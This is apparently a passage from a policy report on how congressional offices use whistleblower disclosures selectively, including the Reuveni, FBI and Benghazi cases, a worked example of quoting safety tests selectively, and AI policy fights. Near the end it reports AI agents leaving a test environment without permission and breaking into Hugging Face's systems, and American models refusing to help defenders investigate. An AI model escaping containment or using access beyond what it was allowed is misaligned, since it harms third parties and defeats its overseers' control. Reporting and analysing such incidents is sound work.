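Each party could use the other's conduct as an excuse. Republicans withheld Allen's interview because Democrats had released parts of earlier ones, and Democrats said that Republicans had been giving the press their own version. Months earlier, Friend had complained that Jordan's Republicans used his disclosure for "campaign rocket fuel" and short appearances on Fox News. During questioning meant to discredit Friend, Wasserman Schultz quoted this complaint to embarrass the Republicans.

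Allen's later history counts against the Democrats who relied on the FBI's judgment. In 2024, under President Biden, the FBI restored his clearance and agreed to give him full back pay, on condition that he resign, according to *FBI Whistleblower Settlements* (2025), published by Leavitt's group, Empower Oversight. Both sides settled without admitting wrongdoing (Newsmax, *FBI Whistleblower Regains Security Clearance Following Jan 6. Claims*, 2024), so the agreement doesn't prove retaliation, but it does suggest that members should not have treated the loss of his clearance as proof of disloyalty.

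The argument resumed over settlements paid to FBI employees. In August 2025 the Trump administration settled with more of them after months of talks that Grassley's office said it had "mediated", according to Courthouse News. In May 2026 Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, attacked the settlements as corrupt. *Classified Leaks, January 6, and Paying for Sex* (2026), from the committee's Democrats, lists serious allegations, including that one agent had entered a restricted area during the Capitol riot and lied about it. Its headline also calls the recipients "MAGA FBI Agents". Grassley replied in *Democrat Attacks Against Whistleblowers Are a Disgrace* (2026) that the inspector general had cleared an official wrongly accused of taking part in the riot, and that some recipients weren't Trump supporters.

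Outsiders cannot settle these disputes without the personnel files. But the episode shows that a senator can obtain much more for a source when his party controls the employer. A member cannot make a private company reinstate anyone, but here a Republican chair could help sources obtain back pay and security clearances from a Republican Justice Department. The help also came through people Grassley knew. Empower Oversight's founder, Jason Foster, was once his chief investigative counsel, and Leavitt also worked for Grassley. Sources without such connections, or whose disclosures hurt the administration, could expect less help.

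### Erez Reuveni

Erez Reuveni's case reversed the parties' positions in 2025. The Justice Department had fired Reuveni, a senior immigration lawyer, that spring. On 24 June he sent Congress and the department's inspector general a disclosure about Emil Bove, a senior official whom Trump had nominated to a federal appeals court. Reuveni alleged that Bove had told colleagues, in obscene terms, that they might have to ignore court orders stopping deportation flights. The New York Times reported the disclosure that day, and the Senate Judiciary Committee held its hearing on Bove the next day.

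Dick Durbin of Illinois, the committee's ranking member, thanked Reuveni the same day and urged Republicans not to confirm Bove. In *Durbin Statement On Whistleblower Disclosures By Erez Reuveni On Emil Bove's Nomination* (2025), from his office, he called the claims allegations but also said they showed a wider pattern of misconduct by Trump and his allies. Three days later he asked Reuveni's lawyers for the emails and messages behind the disclosure, in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published. He had used the disclosure to oppose Bove before he had seen most of the evidence for it.

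According to Grassley (2025), in *Nomination of Emil J. Bove III*, Democrats then received the new records on 1 and 7 July, but he did not get them until 10 July, the day the committee had first planned to consider the nomination. All ten Democrats on the committee wrote to him on 14 July that Reuveni had provided the documents to "the Committee", in a letter also released by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). But in their summary of the records, which Grassley's staff reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Majority’s Analysis of the Minority’s Summary of Documents Substantiating Erez Reuveni’s Whistleblower* (2025), the Democrats wrote that he had provided them to the ranking member. Reuveni's lawyers could have avoided this argument by sending the file to both offices at once.

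The administration disputed both Reuveni's claims and his status as a whistleblower. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that he was a leaker, "not a whistleblower" (Washington Examiner, 2025). Grassley publicly disagreed about his status. His first question to Bove was about the allegation, which Bove denied under oath. Grassley's staff reviewed the documents and interviewed four other people who had attended the meeting. All four said that Bove had given no instruction to ignore a court order.

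But Grassley refused the Democrats' request to let Reuveni testify. Coons and Klobuchar, who were then sponsoring the AI whistleblower bill with him, had signed it. Grassley (2025) answered that almost none of the documents mentioned Bove, that the meeting took place before there was any order to disobey, and that Reuveni had left it believing the department would comply. He also pointed out that Durbin, as chair, had refused second hearings on at least four of Biden's nominees.

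Grassley had reason to be wary of accusations that arrive the day before a hearing. During Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination in 2018, his staff interviewed 45 witnesses, and he later referred several people to prosecutors for false statements. Still, Durbin made a good point on the Senate floor that Reuveni was willing to testify under oath and risk prosecution for perjury, which private interviews with one party's staff could not replace. The Democrats also said that Reuveni's text messages from the days around the meeting supported his account. With both men under oath, senators from both parties could have tested the conflicting accounts.

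Two more people came forward against Bove in late July. Grassley said their lawyers had shown the evidence to Democrats and reporters but had given his staff only fragments until the morning of his last speech on the nomination. The Senate confirmed Bove on 29 July by 50 votes to 49. It had again designated the following day National Whistleblower Appreciation Day, without objection (National Whistleblower Center, *Senate Passes Resolution Designating July 30, 2025 as National Whistleblower Appreciation Day*, 2025). Democrats complained that Grassley was celebrating whistleblowers a day after the Senate had ignored several of them (Raw Story, *Fourth whistleblower comes out against Emil Bove*, 2025).

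Grassley did better than most of his party. He defended Reuveni's right to come forward against his own president's appointees, and told the Senate that he could disagree with a source's conclusions without abandoning the source. But he also told the Senate that there was "still no scandal" even if most of the claims were true, and he voted for Bove. This was only partial support, because an AI safety researcher needs a member to take the warning seriously as well as protect the person who gives it.

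Grassley accuses Democrats of the same failing when the disclosures are about their side. He complains that they did not help him protect tax investigators who made allegations about the Biden family's case, and that no Democrat attended either of two roundtables he held in 2024 where whistleblowers criticised Biden's border policies. Democrats had some reason to suspect a partisan motive, since it was an election year and Republicans were campaigning on these subjects. But they apparently held no inquiry of their own where these whistleblowers could have spoken.

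Goodman, Mustian and Tucker (2025) interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials or their lawyers for *There are a lot of people concerned he's not the same old*, an Associated Press investigation, and found that some whistleblowers no longer trusted Grassley with material that might harm the Trump administration. Grassley answered that people call him no matter who is president. His staff said that his online portal had received more than 5,300 complaints in 2025, about the same as in earlier years. However, complaints about the current administration could have fallen while others rose.

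The Government Accountability Project, an outside group, has applied the rules more evenly than either party. It represented Reuveni, and Bove accused it of joining a coordinated attack on his nomination. In February 2026 it defended the FBI employees who had given Grassley secret grand jury material from an investigation of Trump. In a statement included in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *ICYMI* (2026), the group took no position on the alleged misconduct because it had not seen the evidence, but insisted that the employees had the right to tell Congress. A lawyer from a group with that record may help an insider more than a sympathetic senator would.

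### Whether insiders at companies have an easier time

The Ukraine, FBI and Reuveni disclosures all concerned the conduct of a president or his Justice Department, so each party knew at once which side it was on. A disclosure about a company need not hurt either party. An engineer who reports a bank's fraud, or an AI company's failed safety test, gives Republicans and Democrats much the same reason to be interested. Companies can spend heavily on elections, but they cannot reward a loyal senator with a judgeship or punish a disloyal one in a party primary as easily as a president can.

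In 2025 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren, who agree on little else, reintroduced a bill to protect people who report securities violations (Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, 2025). The 22 groups that backed Grassley's AI whistleblower bill ranged from the National Decency Coalition to the National Employment Law Project (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Republicans who dislike regulation can support such bills too. Grassley's office quotes him as saying that government is a legitimate "referee" in a free market, and that his AI bill would not end companies' rights to confidentiality.

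But cosponsorship is weak evidence of how members will treat an actual insider. The parties also cooperate on laws about government whistleblowers, and that did not help Reuveni. Grassley's bill to protect FBI whistleblowers has a Democratic cosponsor, Gary Peters of Michigan, yet Grassley introduced it by attacking the Biden administration's "weaponization" of the bureau (Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, *Grassley Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen FBI Whistleblower Protections*).

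The handling of OpenAI's insiders is better evidence, and it has changed for the worse. Members of both parties wrote letters in 2024, but only Democrats wrote the one in October 2026. Circumstances could explain some of the difference. The later letter went out days before an election, its lead author also wanted to pause advanced AI, and the facts of the dismissals were disputed, while the wording of the 2024 contracts was not. Republicans also seem to have stayed silent about the researchers, rather than denouncing them as Bondi denounced Reuveni, and Grassley and Coons were still working together on the whistleblower amendment in June.

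AI disclosures could still lose the advantage that other private-sector disclosures have. The more the government relies on a company's models, or boasts of having approved them, the more a report of a hidden danger also reflects on the administration. An insider who says that a laboratory lost control of a model during testing may also be saying that a federal agency knew and did nothing. The president's party, whichever it was, would then have the same motive to attack the source as the president's party had in 2019.

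The dismissed researchers' case may soon show how far the two-party tradition has weakened. When Democrats take over the committees in January, a chair who wants to keep the tradition could give Republican staff the same documents, invite them to the same interviews and let them call a witness from OpenAI. Republicans would then have to decide whether to take part, which Grassley says Democrats refused to do at his roundtables.

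## How offices publish part of what they are given

An insider can hand an office 300 pages and later see three of them in a press release. Those three pages can be genuine and still give the public a mistaken idea of the other 297.

Offices also hold material back for good reasons. A page may identify the source, describe a weakness that hackers could exploit, or contain private details about people who did nothing wrong. Readers can't tell these omissions from self-serving ones, because they see only what the office published. American law does little to help readers and mostly lets the office choose what to publish.

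### What the law leaves to the office

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but members of Congress, their offices and committees do not have to comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2023). A reporter who suspects that a senator published only the worst page of a test report therefore cannot use the Act to get the other pages from the senator's office. The senator's successor may never see them either, because papers in a personal office traditionally belong to the member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Archival Records of Congress*.

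If an office passes a file to an agency, the public may be able to request the agency's copy unless Congress clearly meant to keep control of it. Courts have rejected claims of control that were too broad or that came only after a requester had sued. An office that forwards a technical warning should therefore state in writing, when it sends the file, that it is keeping control of that file.

An insider can ask for a promise of confidentiality but has little means of enforcing one. *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021), from the House's nonpartisan Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, tells congressional staff to warn sources that an office cannot guarantee confidentiality, partly because so few people may know a fact that the fact itself identifies the source. The Ombuds office's *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* advises staff to get a source's consent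 before acting on the information, but this advice is not binding. It also explains that Congress has no legal duty to act on allegations of crime, and that no restriction stops it from receiving and using a company's trade secrets.

A source who was promised anonymity has a stronger legal position against a newspaper than against a senator. In 1991 the Supreme Court let a campaign adviser sue two newspapers that had named him after promising not to. A source who sued a senator over a similar promise could run into the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects what members of Congress say and do as legislators.

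Two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s show what the clause covers. In June 1971 Mike Gravel, a Democratic senator from Alaska, called a night meeting of the subcommittee on public buildings, which he chaired, and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret history of the Vietnam War. He then placed all 47 volumes in the subcommittee's record. He justified this by saying that the war left less money for public buildings, and the trial judge declined to consider whether that was a good reason. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the justices agreed that nobody could prosecute or question Gravel over the meeting, and gave his aide the same protection for helping him with it.

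The justices did not protect Gravel's arrangement with Beacon Press, a private publisher, because the Senate did not need a book to deliberate. They also allowed a grand jury to ask the aide where the documents came from, as long as the questions did not concern legislative acts. Justice Potter Stewart objected that informants often talk to members only in confidence, for fear of losing their jobs. An AI insider has the same reason to worry, though a grand jury would normally become involved only if prosecutors suspected a crime.

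The other case, *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), is closer to a technical warning, because a senator had summarised a scientist's work for effect. William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, gave a monthly "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful spending. In April 1975 he gave it to agencies that had spent almost half a million dollars on Ronald Hutchinson's research, and mocked them for paying to find out why monkeys clench their jaws. Hutchinson was looking for an objective measure of aggression, which interested NASA and the Navy because they confined people in close quarters for long periods. Before publication, he told Proxmire's aide that the summary was inaccurate and incomplete, but the aide thought it was fair and the office sent it to 275 journalists.

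The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected Senator William Proxmire's Senate speech but not his newsletters or his press release, although the press release was almost identical to the speech. A member could therefore face a libel suit for repeating outside the chamber a statement that would be immune inside it.

This limit matters less than it seems. Libel requires a false statement, so an accurate but one-sided excerpt would give a company a weak case and an insider almost none. Courts have also treated many of a member's remarks to the press as part of the job. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the government then replaces the member as the defendant, and it has not agreed to be sued for libel. A cautious office can also put an excerpt into a floor speech or a hearing record, where reporters can quote it. The Ombuds recommends releasing sensitive material in a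 way that the clause protects. The clause may influence where an office publishes an excerpt, but it doesn't give the office a reason to publish the whole file.

### The rules Congress sets for itself

The House protects a source's name more carefully than the rest of a disclosure. Its code of conduct, in the *Rules of the House of Representatives* for 2025 and 2026, forbids members and staff to knowingly publish the identity of someone who has reported wrongdoing under a federal law that protects disclosures to Congress. They may do so if the person consents in writing or has already gone public, or if two-thirds of a committee votes that it is in the public interest. The same clause expressly lets them publish the substance of a disclosure if it doesn't identify the source. Even the protection for names might not cover AI insiders until Congress passes a law such as S. 1792. The House code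 doesn't bind senators.

Committee rules also restrict what offices may publish, but only for material that belongs to a committee. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules that Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains that nobody may release evidence from a closed session without the committee's authorisation, and that a majority of the committee must be present for the vote. Members may not copy such records or take personal notes from them. When a committee approves a report, members who disagree get at least two days to file their own views, so the minority can officially describe what the majority left out.

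The Senate threatens harsher punishment. Under Rule XXIX, in the *United States Senate Manual, 110th Congress*, a senator who discloses confidential committee business can be expelled, and an aide can be dismissed. Expulsion takes a two-thirds vote, so a party can nearly always protect its own members.

None of these committee rules covers a file that an insider emails to a representative's personal office. The representative can publish a page of it without asking anyone. If the insider gave the same file to a committee in closed session, the representative would need a committee vote to publish any of it. The vote restrains the chair less, because the chair's party has the most votes.

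### Excerpts and full transcripts

The House committee on the 2012 attacks in Benghazi, Libya, which killed four Americans, used these powers unevenly. Chaired by Trey Gowdy, a South Carolina Republican, it questioned many witnesses in private, including Sidney Blumenthal, a friend of Hillary Clinton who had emailed her about Libya while she was secretary of state. In June 2015 Gowdy published Blumenthal's emails but withheld the transcript of his testimony, in which he had answered hundreds of questions about them. The committee's Democrats complained in press releases that Gowdy had not officially published an email from any other witness in more than a year. They also said he had admitted that the emails had nothing to do with the attacks. They asked for a vote on the transcript, and in July Gowdy decided not to hold it on the scheduled day.

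The same argument broke out over the committee's nine-hour interview with Cheryl Mills, Clinton's former chief of staff, on 3 September. Democrats said that Republicans had begun leaking inaccurate accounts of her testimony within minutes of calling it confidential. According to CBS News' *Benghazi Committee Democrats will release interview transcript*, Democrats responded in early October by publishing excerpts and giving Gowdy and the State Department five days to propose cuts to the rest of the transcript. Gowdy's spokesman accused them of "selectively leaking and spinning" the interview to defend Clinton. Both complaints were reasonable, since each party had published only the parts that suited it.

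Democrats then released the full 307 pages on 21 October, the day before Clinton was due to testify. They said the transcript contained no evidence that she or other senior officials had ordered the military to "stand down" during the attacks. According to WHDH's *Democrats release Benghazi testimony of top Clinton aide*, the Republicans who had alleged such an order did not sit on the committee, so the transcript did not show that Gowdy had made an error. But readers could now check the Democrats' summary against the full transcript, which the excerpts had not allowed.

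Gowdy argued for keeping interviews private because publishing them might make future witnesses less candid, according to the Washington Examiner's *Benghazi Dems release testimony of top Clinton aide* (2015). An AI insider who describes colleagues by name would probably agree with him. The argument did not apply well to Mills, because her lawyers had offered a public hearing beforehand and Gowdy had declined, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Issues Statement on Inaccurate Republican Leaks About Limited Immunity*. It also did not justify his publishing Blumenthal's emails.

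Republicans had already damaged their own case. A week before the Democrats published their excerpts, Kevin McCarthy, the House majority leader, had said on Fox News that Clinton's poll numbers were falling and credited the committee. The public did not see the rest of the interviews until June 2016, when Democrats published every unclassified transcript they held, according to the Office of Nancy Pelosi's *Pelosi Statement on Democrats' Benghazi Report and Transcript Release* (2016).

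In January 2018 a Democrat released a transcript against the chair's wishes. Glenn Simpson, co-founder of the research firm behind a dossier of allegations about Donald Trump and Russia, Fusion GPS, had talked to Senate Judiciary Committee staff from both parties for ten hours. He later asked the committee to publish the interview, but Grassley, the chair, indicated that he would not. The next day Dianne Feinstein of California, the ranking member, published 312 pages of it. Turner and Levine (2018), in *Sen. Feinstein, top Judiciary committee Democrat, releases transcript of Fusion GPS interview*, called the decision unilateral, but according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein* press release, the other Democrats on the committee supported it.

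Feinstein said that people had been spreading misinformation about the interview and that Americans should be able to judge it for themselves. PBS News' *Read the full transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's interview* quotes Grassley's reply that she had made it harder for the committee to get candid voluntary testimony. She later said she regretted not telling him before releasing the transcript. His objection is weaker than usual here because the witness himself had asked for publication.

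The transcript corrected the common claim that the dossier was the only basis for the FBI's investigation. WDIY's *How The Fusion GPS Founder's Testimony Fits In The Russia Saga* (2018) reported that the FBI had other grounds. But the transcript also spread Simpson's mistaken statement that the FBI had a source inside Trump's organisation, which reporters soon traced to a tip from an Australian diplomat. A full transcript lets readers check whether others have quoted a witness accurately, but they need other sources to check whether he was right.

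Feinstein published only the interview that helped her party. In May 2018 the committee published its interviews about a 2016 meeting between Trump's advisers and a Russian lawyer.

### Rival memos about a secret file

Three weeks after Feinstein's release, the House Intelligence Committee began publishing summaries of a file that the public could not see. The FBI had obtained secret court orders to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Devin Nunes, the California Republican who chaired the committee, commissioned a short memo on the applications. In it, Republicans accused the FBI of relying on the dossier without telling the court who had paid for it. On 29 January 2018 they voted to publish their memo and voted down a request to publish the Democrats' reply with it. Trump, who could have objected to publication, allowed it on 2 February.

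The parties disputed the memo's accuracy the same day (Kruzel, 2018, *Fight erupts over GOP intel memo's accuracy*). Trump held up the Democrats' reply, written under Adam Schiff, until they removed some classified details, so it came out on 24 February. The Democrats said that the FBI had not abused its surveillance powers and had made only "narrow use" of the dossier. Kruzel rated the "narrow use" claim as under dispute because outsiders could not check it against the file (2018, *Democrats' memo pushes back GOP claims about Russia*).

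The public got a heavily redacted version of the applications in July 2018. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, who had seen everything, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in them and found that the dossier had played a "central and essential" part in the decision to seek the first order. Nunes (2019) wrote to Schiff that the findings dramatically contradicted the Democratic memo. He was right, but his own memo also had faults. Lawfare's *About That Presidential Medal of Freedom* concludes that Nunes's memo contained a good deal of truth, that parts of it still look like deliberate attempts to deceive, and that Schiff was wrong on critical points. emptywheel's *Nunes Memo v Schiff Memo* checks both memos paragraph by paragraph and also finds neither entirely right.

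Publishing one summary from each party did not give the public an accurate account. Republicans had reason to mention the FBI's failings but not the evidence that justified its suspicions, and Democrats had reason to do the reverse. Someone who read both memos in February 2018 would have known what the parties disagreed about but not who was right. It took 22 months, and an investigator with access to the whole file and no stake in either memo, to settle that.

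### Complete documents and unchecked claims

Offices can also mislead by publishing a complete document before anyone has checked its contents. Two Republican releases about the Biden family in the summer of 2023 had very different results.

Gary Shapley and Joseph Ziegler, investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), told the House Ways and Means Committee that the Justice Department had slowed and weakened a tax case against Hunter Biden, the president's son. Tax records are confidential by law, so a single member could not lawfully have published the interviews. The committee could publish them by a vote, and in June its Republican majority approved this on party lines. It released both transcripts nearly in full, with some names removed, before it had heard from the prosecutors the two men accused.

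David Weiss, the prosecutor in charge, later told another House committee that nobody had prevented him from bringing charges, although Shapley had recalled him saying in 2022 that the decision was not his. But Weiss and other prosecutors confirmed that two federal prosecutors' offices had declined to join him in the case, much as the agents had reported. Hunter Biden pleaded guilty to tax charges in September 2024, and his father pardoned him that December. The IRS agents were right that there was a strong case to bring, though others disputed their account of why it moved slowly.

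Grassley's release a month later turned out much worse. On 20 July 2023 he published an FBI form recording an informant's account of a $5 million bribe that a Ukrainian energy executive had supposedly paid to Joe Biden. The FBI uses such forms to log what informants say, whether or not it is true. Fox News' *Grassley releases unclassified FBI form containing details of Biden criminal bribery scheme* reports that Grassley got the form from Justice Department whistleblowers. He said people could now read it "without the filter of politicians or bureaucrats".

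The filter would have been useful because a reader who had only the FBI form could not tell whether the informant was honest. The Associated Press (2023) described the contents as raw and unverified, and Barton (2023), in *Iowa's Chuck Grassley releases FBI memo with unverified claims*, noted that earlier inquiries had found no evidence of the scheme. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2023) said that Trump's own Justice Department had undercut the allegations and that publishing the form endangered FBI sources. Similarly, a reader with one page of a safety test could not tell whether the test was sound.

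In February 2024 prosecutors charged the informant, Alexander Smirnov, with lying to the FBI. Grassley and Ron Johnson, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, responded that the indictment did not answer their questions about how Weiss had investigated the form. They had a point, because the FBI had held the form since 2020 but Weiss's prosecutors did not begin looking into the claim until the summer Grassley published it. Smirnov pleaded guilty that December, admitted inventing the story and received a six-year sentence. Trump's Justice Department said in 2025 that it was reviewing the case.

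The whistleblowers who gave Grassley the form may have acted in good faith, since it was a genuine FBI record, but the informant's claim in it was false. An AI company's internal report can also be genuine but wrong.

### What three failed tests would tell a reader

The evidence that offices selectively release insiders' disclosures comes from subjects other than AI, because the OpenAI disputes of 2024 and 2026 are not clear examples. In 2024 Grassley's office passed the insiders' letter to a news agency, and in 2026 House Democrats based their questions largely on press reports and the companies' own answers. Selective release would also be harder to notice in an AI case. In the disputes from 2015 to 2023, members of the other party had usually seen the same records and could say what was missing, but when an insider gives records to a single senator, perhaps no one else in Congress sees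 them.

Safety tests are particularly easy to quote selectively because a company often runs many on one model. A simple calculation shows how much the choice of results can matter. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the company runs ten independent tests on it. A dangerous model fails each test with probability 0.5, and a safe one with probability 0.2. The model fails three tests, and an insider gives all ten results to a member of Congress.

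The easiest way to combine the results is to use odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A failed test multiplies the odds of danger by 0.5 ÷ 0.2, which is 2.5. A passed test multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, which is 0.625. Dividing the final odds by one plus those odds gives the probability.

Someone who sees all ten results combines three failures and seven passes:

0.25 × 2.5³ × 0.625⁷ = 0.25 × 15.625 × 0.0373 ≈ 0.146, or a probability of about 13%.

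The full record is mildly reassuring, because a safe model would fail two tests on average and a dangerous one five. But suppose that the office publishes only the three failures, and a reader takes them for a fair sample of the results. This reader leaves out the seven passes:

0.25 × 2.5³ ≈ 3.91, or about 80%.

A more careful reader knows that the company ran ten tests, and that this office publishes exactly three failures whenever it has at least three. For this reader, the release shows only that three or more tests failed. A dangerous model fails fewer than three of ten with probability (1 + 10 + 45) ÷ 1,024, about 5.5%, so it fails three or more with probability 94.5%. For a safe model, the chances of no failures, one and two are about 10.7%, 26.8% and 30.2%, which leaves 32.2% for three or more. The careful reader therefore multiplies the odds by 94.5 ÷ 32.2, or about 2.93:

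0.25 × 2.93 ≈ 0.73, or about 42%.

This reader has reasoned correctly but is still far from the 13% that the full record supports. If seven tests fail instead of three, the reader's estimate is too low instead of too high. The full record then gives odds of 0.25 × 2.5⁷ × 0.625³ ≈ 37.3, or a probability of about 97%, but the office again publishes three failures and the reader again arrives at 42%.

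| Tests failed out of ten | Full record | Careful reader of the release | Reader who takes it for a fair sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 4 | 37% | 42% | 80% |
| 5 | 70% | 42% | 80% |
| 6 | 90% | 42% | 80% |
| 7 | 97% | 42% | 80% |

Selection can therefore make weak and strong warnings look alike. If an office is known for publishing only the worst results, an insider with seven failures is hurt more than one with three, because careful readers will discount the warning as if it might rest on only three. The office may not intend to mislead anyone. Three examples fit in a letter, and an aide could easily think that the other four would add nothing.

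The probabilities here are invented, and real tests are more complicated. Tests of one model often share a weakness, so ten results may contain less information than ten independent ones. Some failures are also more serious than others. If a model gives usable help with a biological weapon in one test, the company may need to act even if the model passed all the others. Readers also rarely know an office's habits as exactly as the careful reader in this example does, and they may overestimate or underestimate how selectively it publishes.

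An office could remove most of the error in this example by publishing both the number of tests and the number of failures. Seven failures out of ten would take up one line of a press release and seldom reveal who had supplied the figures. The counts would still depend on which tests reached the office. A worried insider may have copied only the tests that seemed alarming, and the company may have run 50 others. When the company publishes its own safety results, it is tempted to include only the reassuring tests, so a reader should ask it for the same two numbers.

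## How warnings are put to use for industrial policy and party programmes

An office can quote a disclosure in full and still use it to argue for something the insider never had in mind. A report that a model got out of control doesn't settle what the government should do about it. To reach a policy, a member has to add other beliefs, for instance about whether companies tell the truth, whether federal agencies are competent, or how China would react. Members disagree about these much more than about what happened.

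### One break-in, several policies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment without permission and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and begun investigating when OpenAI contacted it. Hardly anyone in Congress disputed this account, but within two months members had cited it to support at least five different policies.

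The first and most modest request came on 31 July, when Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its Democratic ranking member, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In a letter published by House Homeland Security Democrats (2026), they said they were concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice in time. A conservative and a progressive could sign the same letter because asking for a briefing requires only the belief that Congress should know more.

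Objections to government control of AI seem to depend partly on who is running the government. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models. His request assumes that the agencies would spot dangers the company missed and would handle the information well. Democrats had made a similar request in July 2024, when five senators wrote to OpenAI asking it to let agencies test its next major model before release. *Dem Senators Demand Pre-Access to OpenAI Model*, an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, presented this as a bid for privileged government access. Yet a Republican administration went much further in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a security concern it did not make public.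 Anthropic could not reliably tell who was foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, argued for compulsory audits. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September about findings that had emerged since July, including nearly 20,000 messages that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website. He also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had restricted its outside auditors to data from a single week. He concluded that the government needed powers like those in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced in 2025, before the break-in.

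Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, drew the most drastic conclusion. In a letter to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, he cited the break-in and similar incidents at the other two companies to demand a pause, according to TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development*. His bill with Casar would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Unlike the case for an audit, the case for these measures assumes that stronger models are harder to contain, that a law could define superintelligence clearly enough to enforce the ban, and that developers abroad would stop as well.

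Sanders's answer to the last of these problems is to work with China. In April 2026 he brought together American and Chinese researchers to discuss what he calls an existential threat. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) contrasts this with the view, common in both parties, that AI is a race between the two countries.

Five Democratic senators, including Coons, used the same break-in to argue for staying ahead in that race. They told senior officials on 3 August that the government could not be passive when models behaved like this. But they focused mostly on the June restrictions on Anthropic, which they thought would drive customers to Chinese models. They added that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the attack, because American ones kept refusing to help. They wanted clear rules in law, so that companies could predict when the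 government might restrict a model.

Someone who wants fewer restrictions could also cite that detail about Chinese models as proof that safeguards help China, because American models refused after their developers had trained them not to assist with hacking. Ogles and Ramirez had also noticed that safeguards can get in the way of defenders, but they only asked to understand the problem better.

A member could consistently support a briefing, audits and agency access together. But banning superintelligence conflicts with racing to build better models than China. The break-in can't settle which policy is right, because it provides no evidence about what Chinese developers would do if American ones stopped.

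### The weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, and that people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity by leaving. Several current employees backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

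These warnings express beliefs about risk, unlike a report of a failed test. Outsiders can check whether people at AI companies hold such beliefs, and Coxon's colleagues confirmed that some do, but no test can show whether the risk is 10% or 1%. Coxon went straight to the public, so no congressional office could choose which parts to release, but members were soon using his words for their own purposes.

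Sanders and Casar had already announced their bill when Coxon resigned. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported the announcement on 4 September. Readers who first heard of the bill a week later, in news stories that also covered Coxon, could easily have mistaken it for a response to him. The sponsors formally unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would create a new federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

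Hawley's letter to Altman, dated 9 September, made more direct use of the warnings. As chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, he opened an investigation into the break-in and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and produce a long list of documents. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically after its researchers learned what the agents were doing. He also complained that OpenAI had blacked out important details in its own report, and documents could confirm or refute both points.

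Hawley then cited the extinction warnings, writing that three Anthropic researchers had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In the posts that news reports quoted, only Hubinger gave that figure. Coxon and a third researcher, Samuel Marks, said that AI could cause human extinction but gave no number. They may have agreed with the figure elsewhere, but on this evidence the letter attributes one person's estimate to all three. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) describes the posts as "fuel for his inquiry" and quotes Hawley's question about who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

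Van Hollen's request for agency access became public on 10 September, the same day as Hawley's investigation. OpenAI gave both senators the same general answer through a spokesman, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The company called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and pointed to the detailed report it had already published.

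Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

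The briefing did take place, and Cirrone (2026) calls it bipartisan in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. No list of attending senators seems to be public, so it is hard to know how many Republicans heard the evidence. Cotra could describe what had happened at Hugging Face, and Hinton and Tegmark are well known for urging caution. A sceptical senator might have learned more if someone with a different view of the risks had also spoken. Tegmark told Fox News that he wanted an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The briefing therefore also gave an advocate of a particular policy a private audience with lawmakers.

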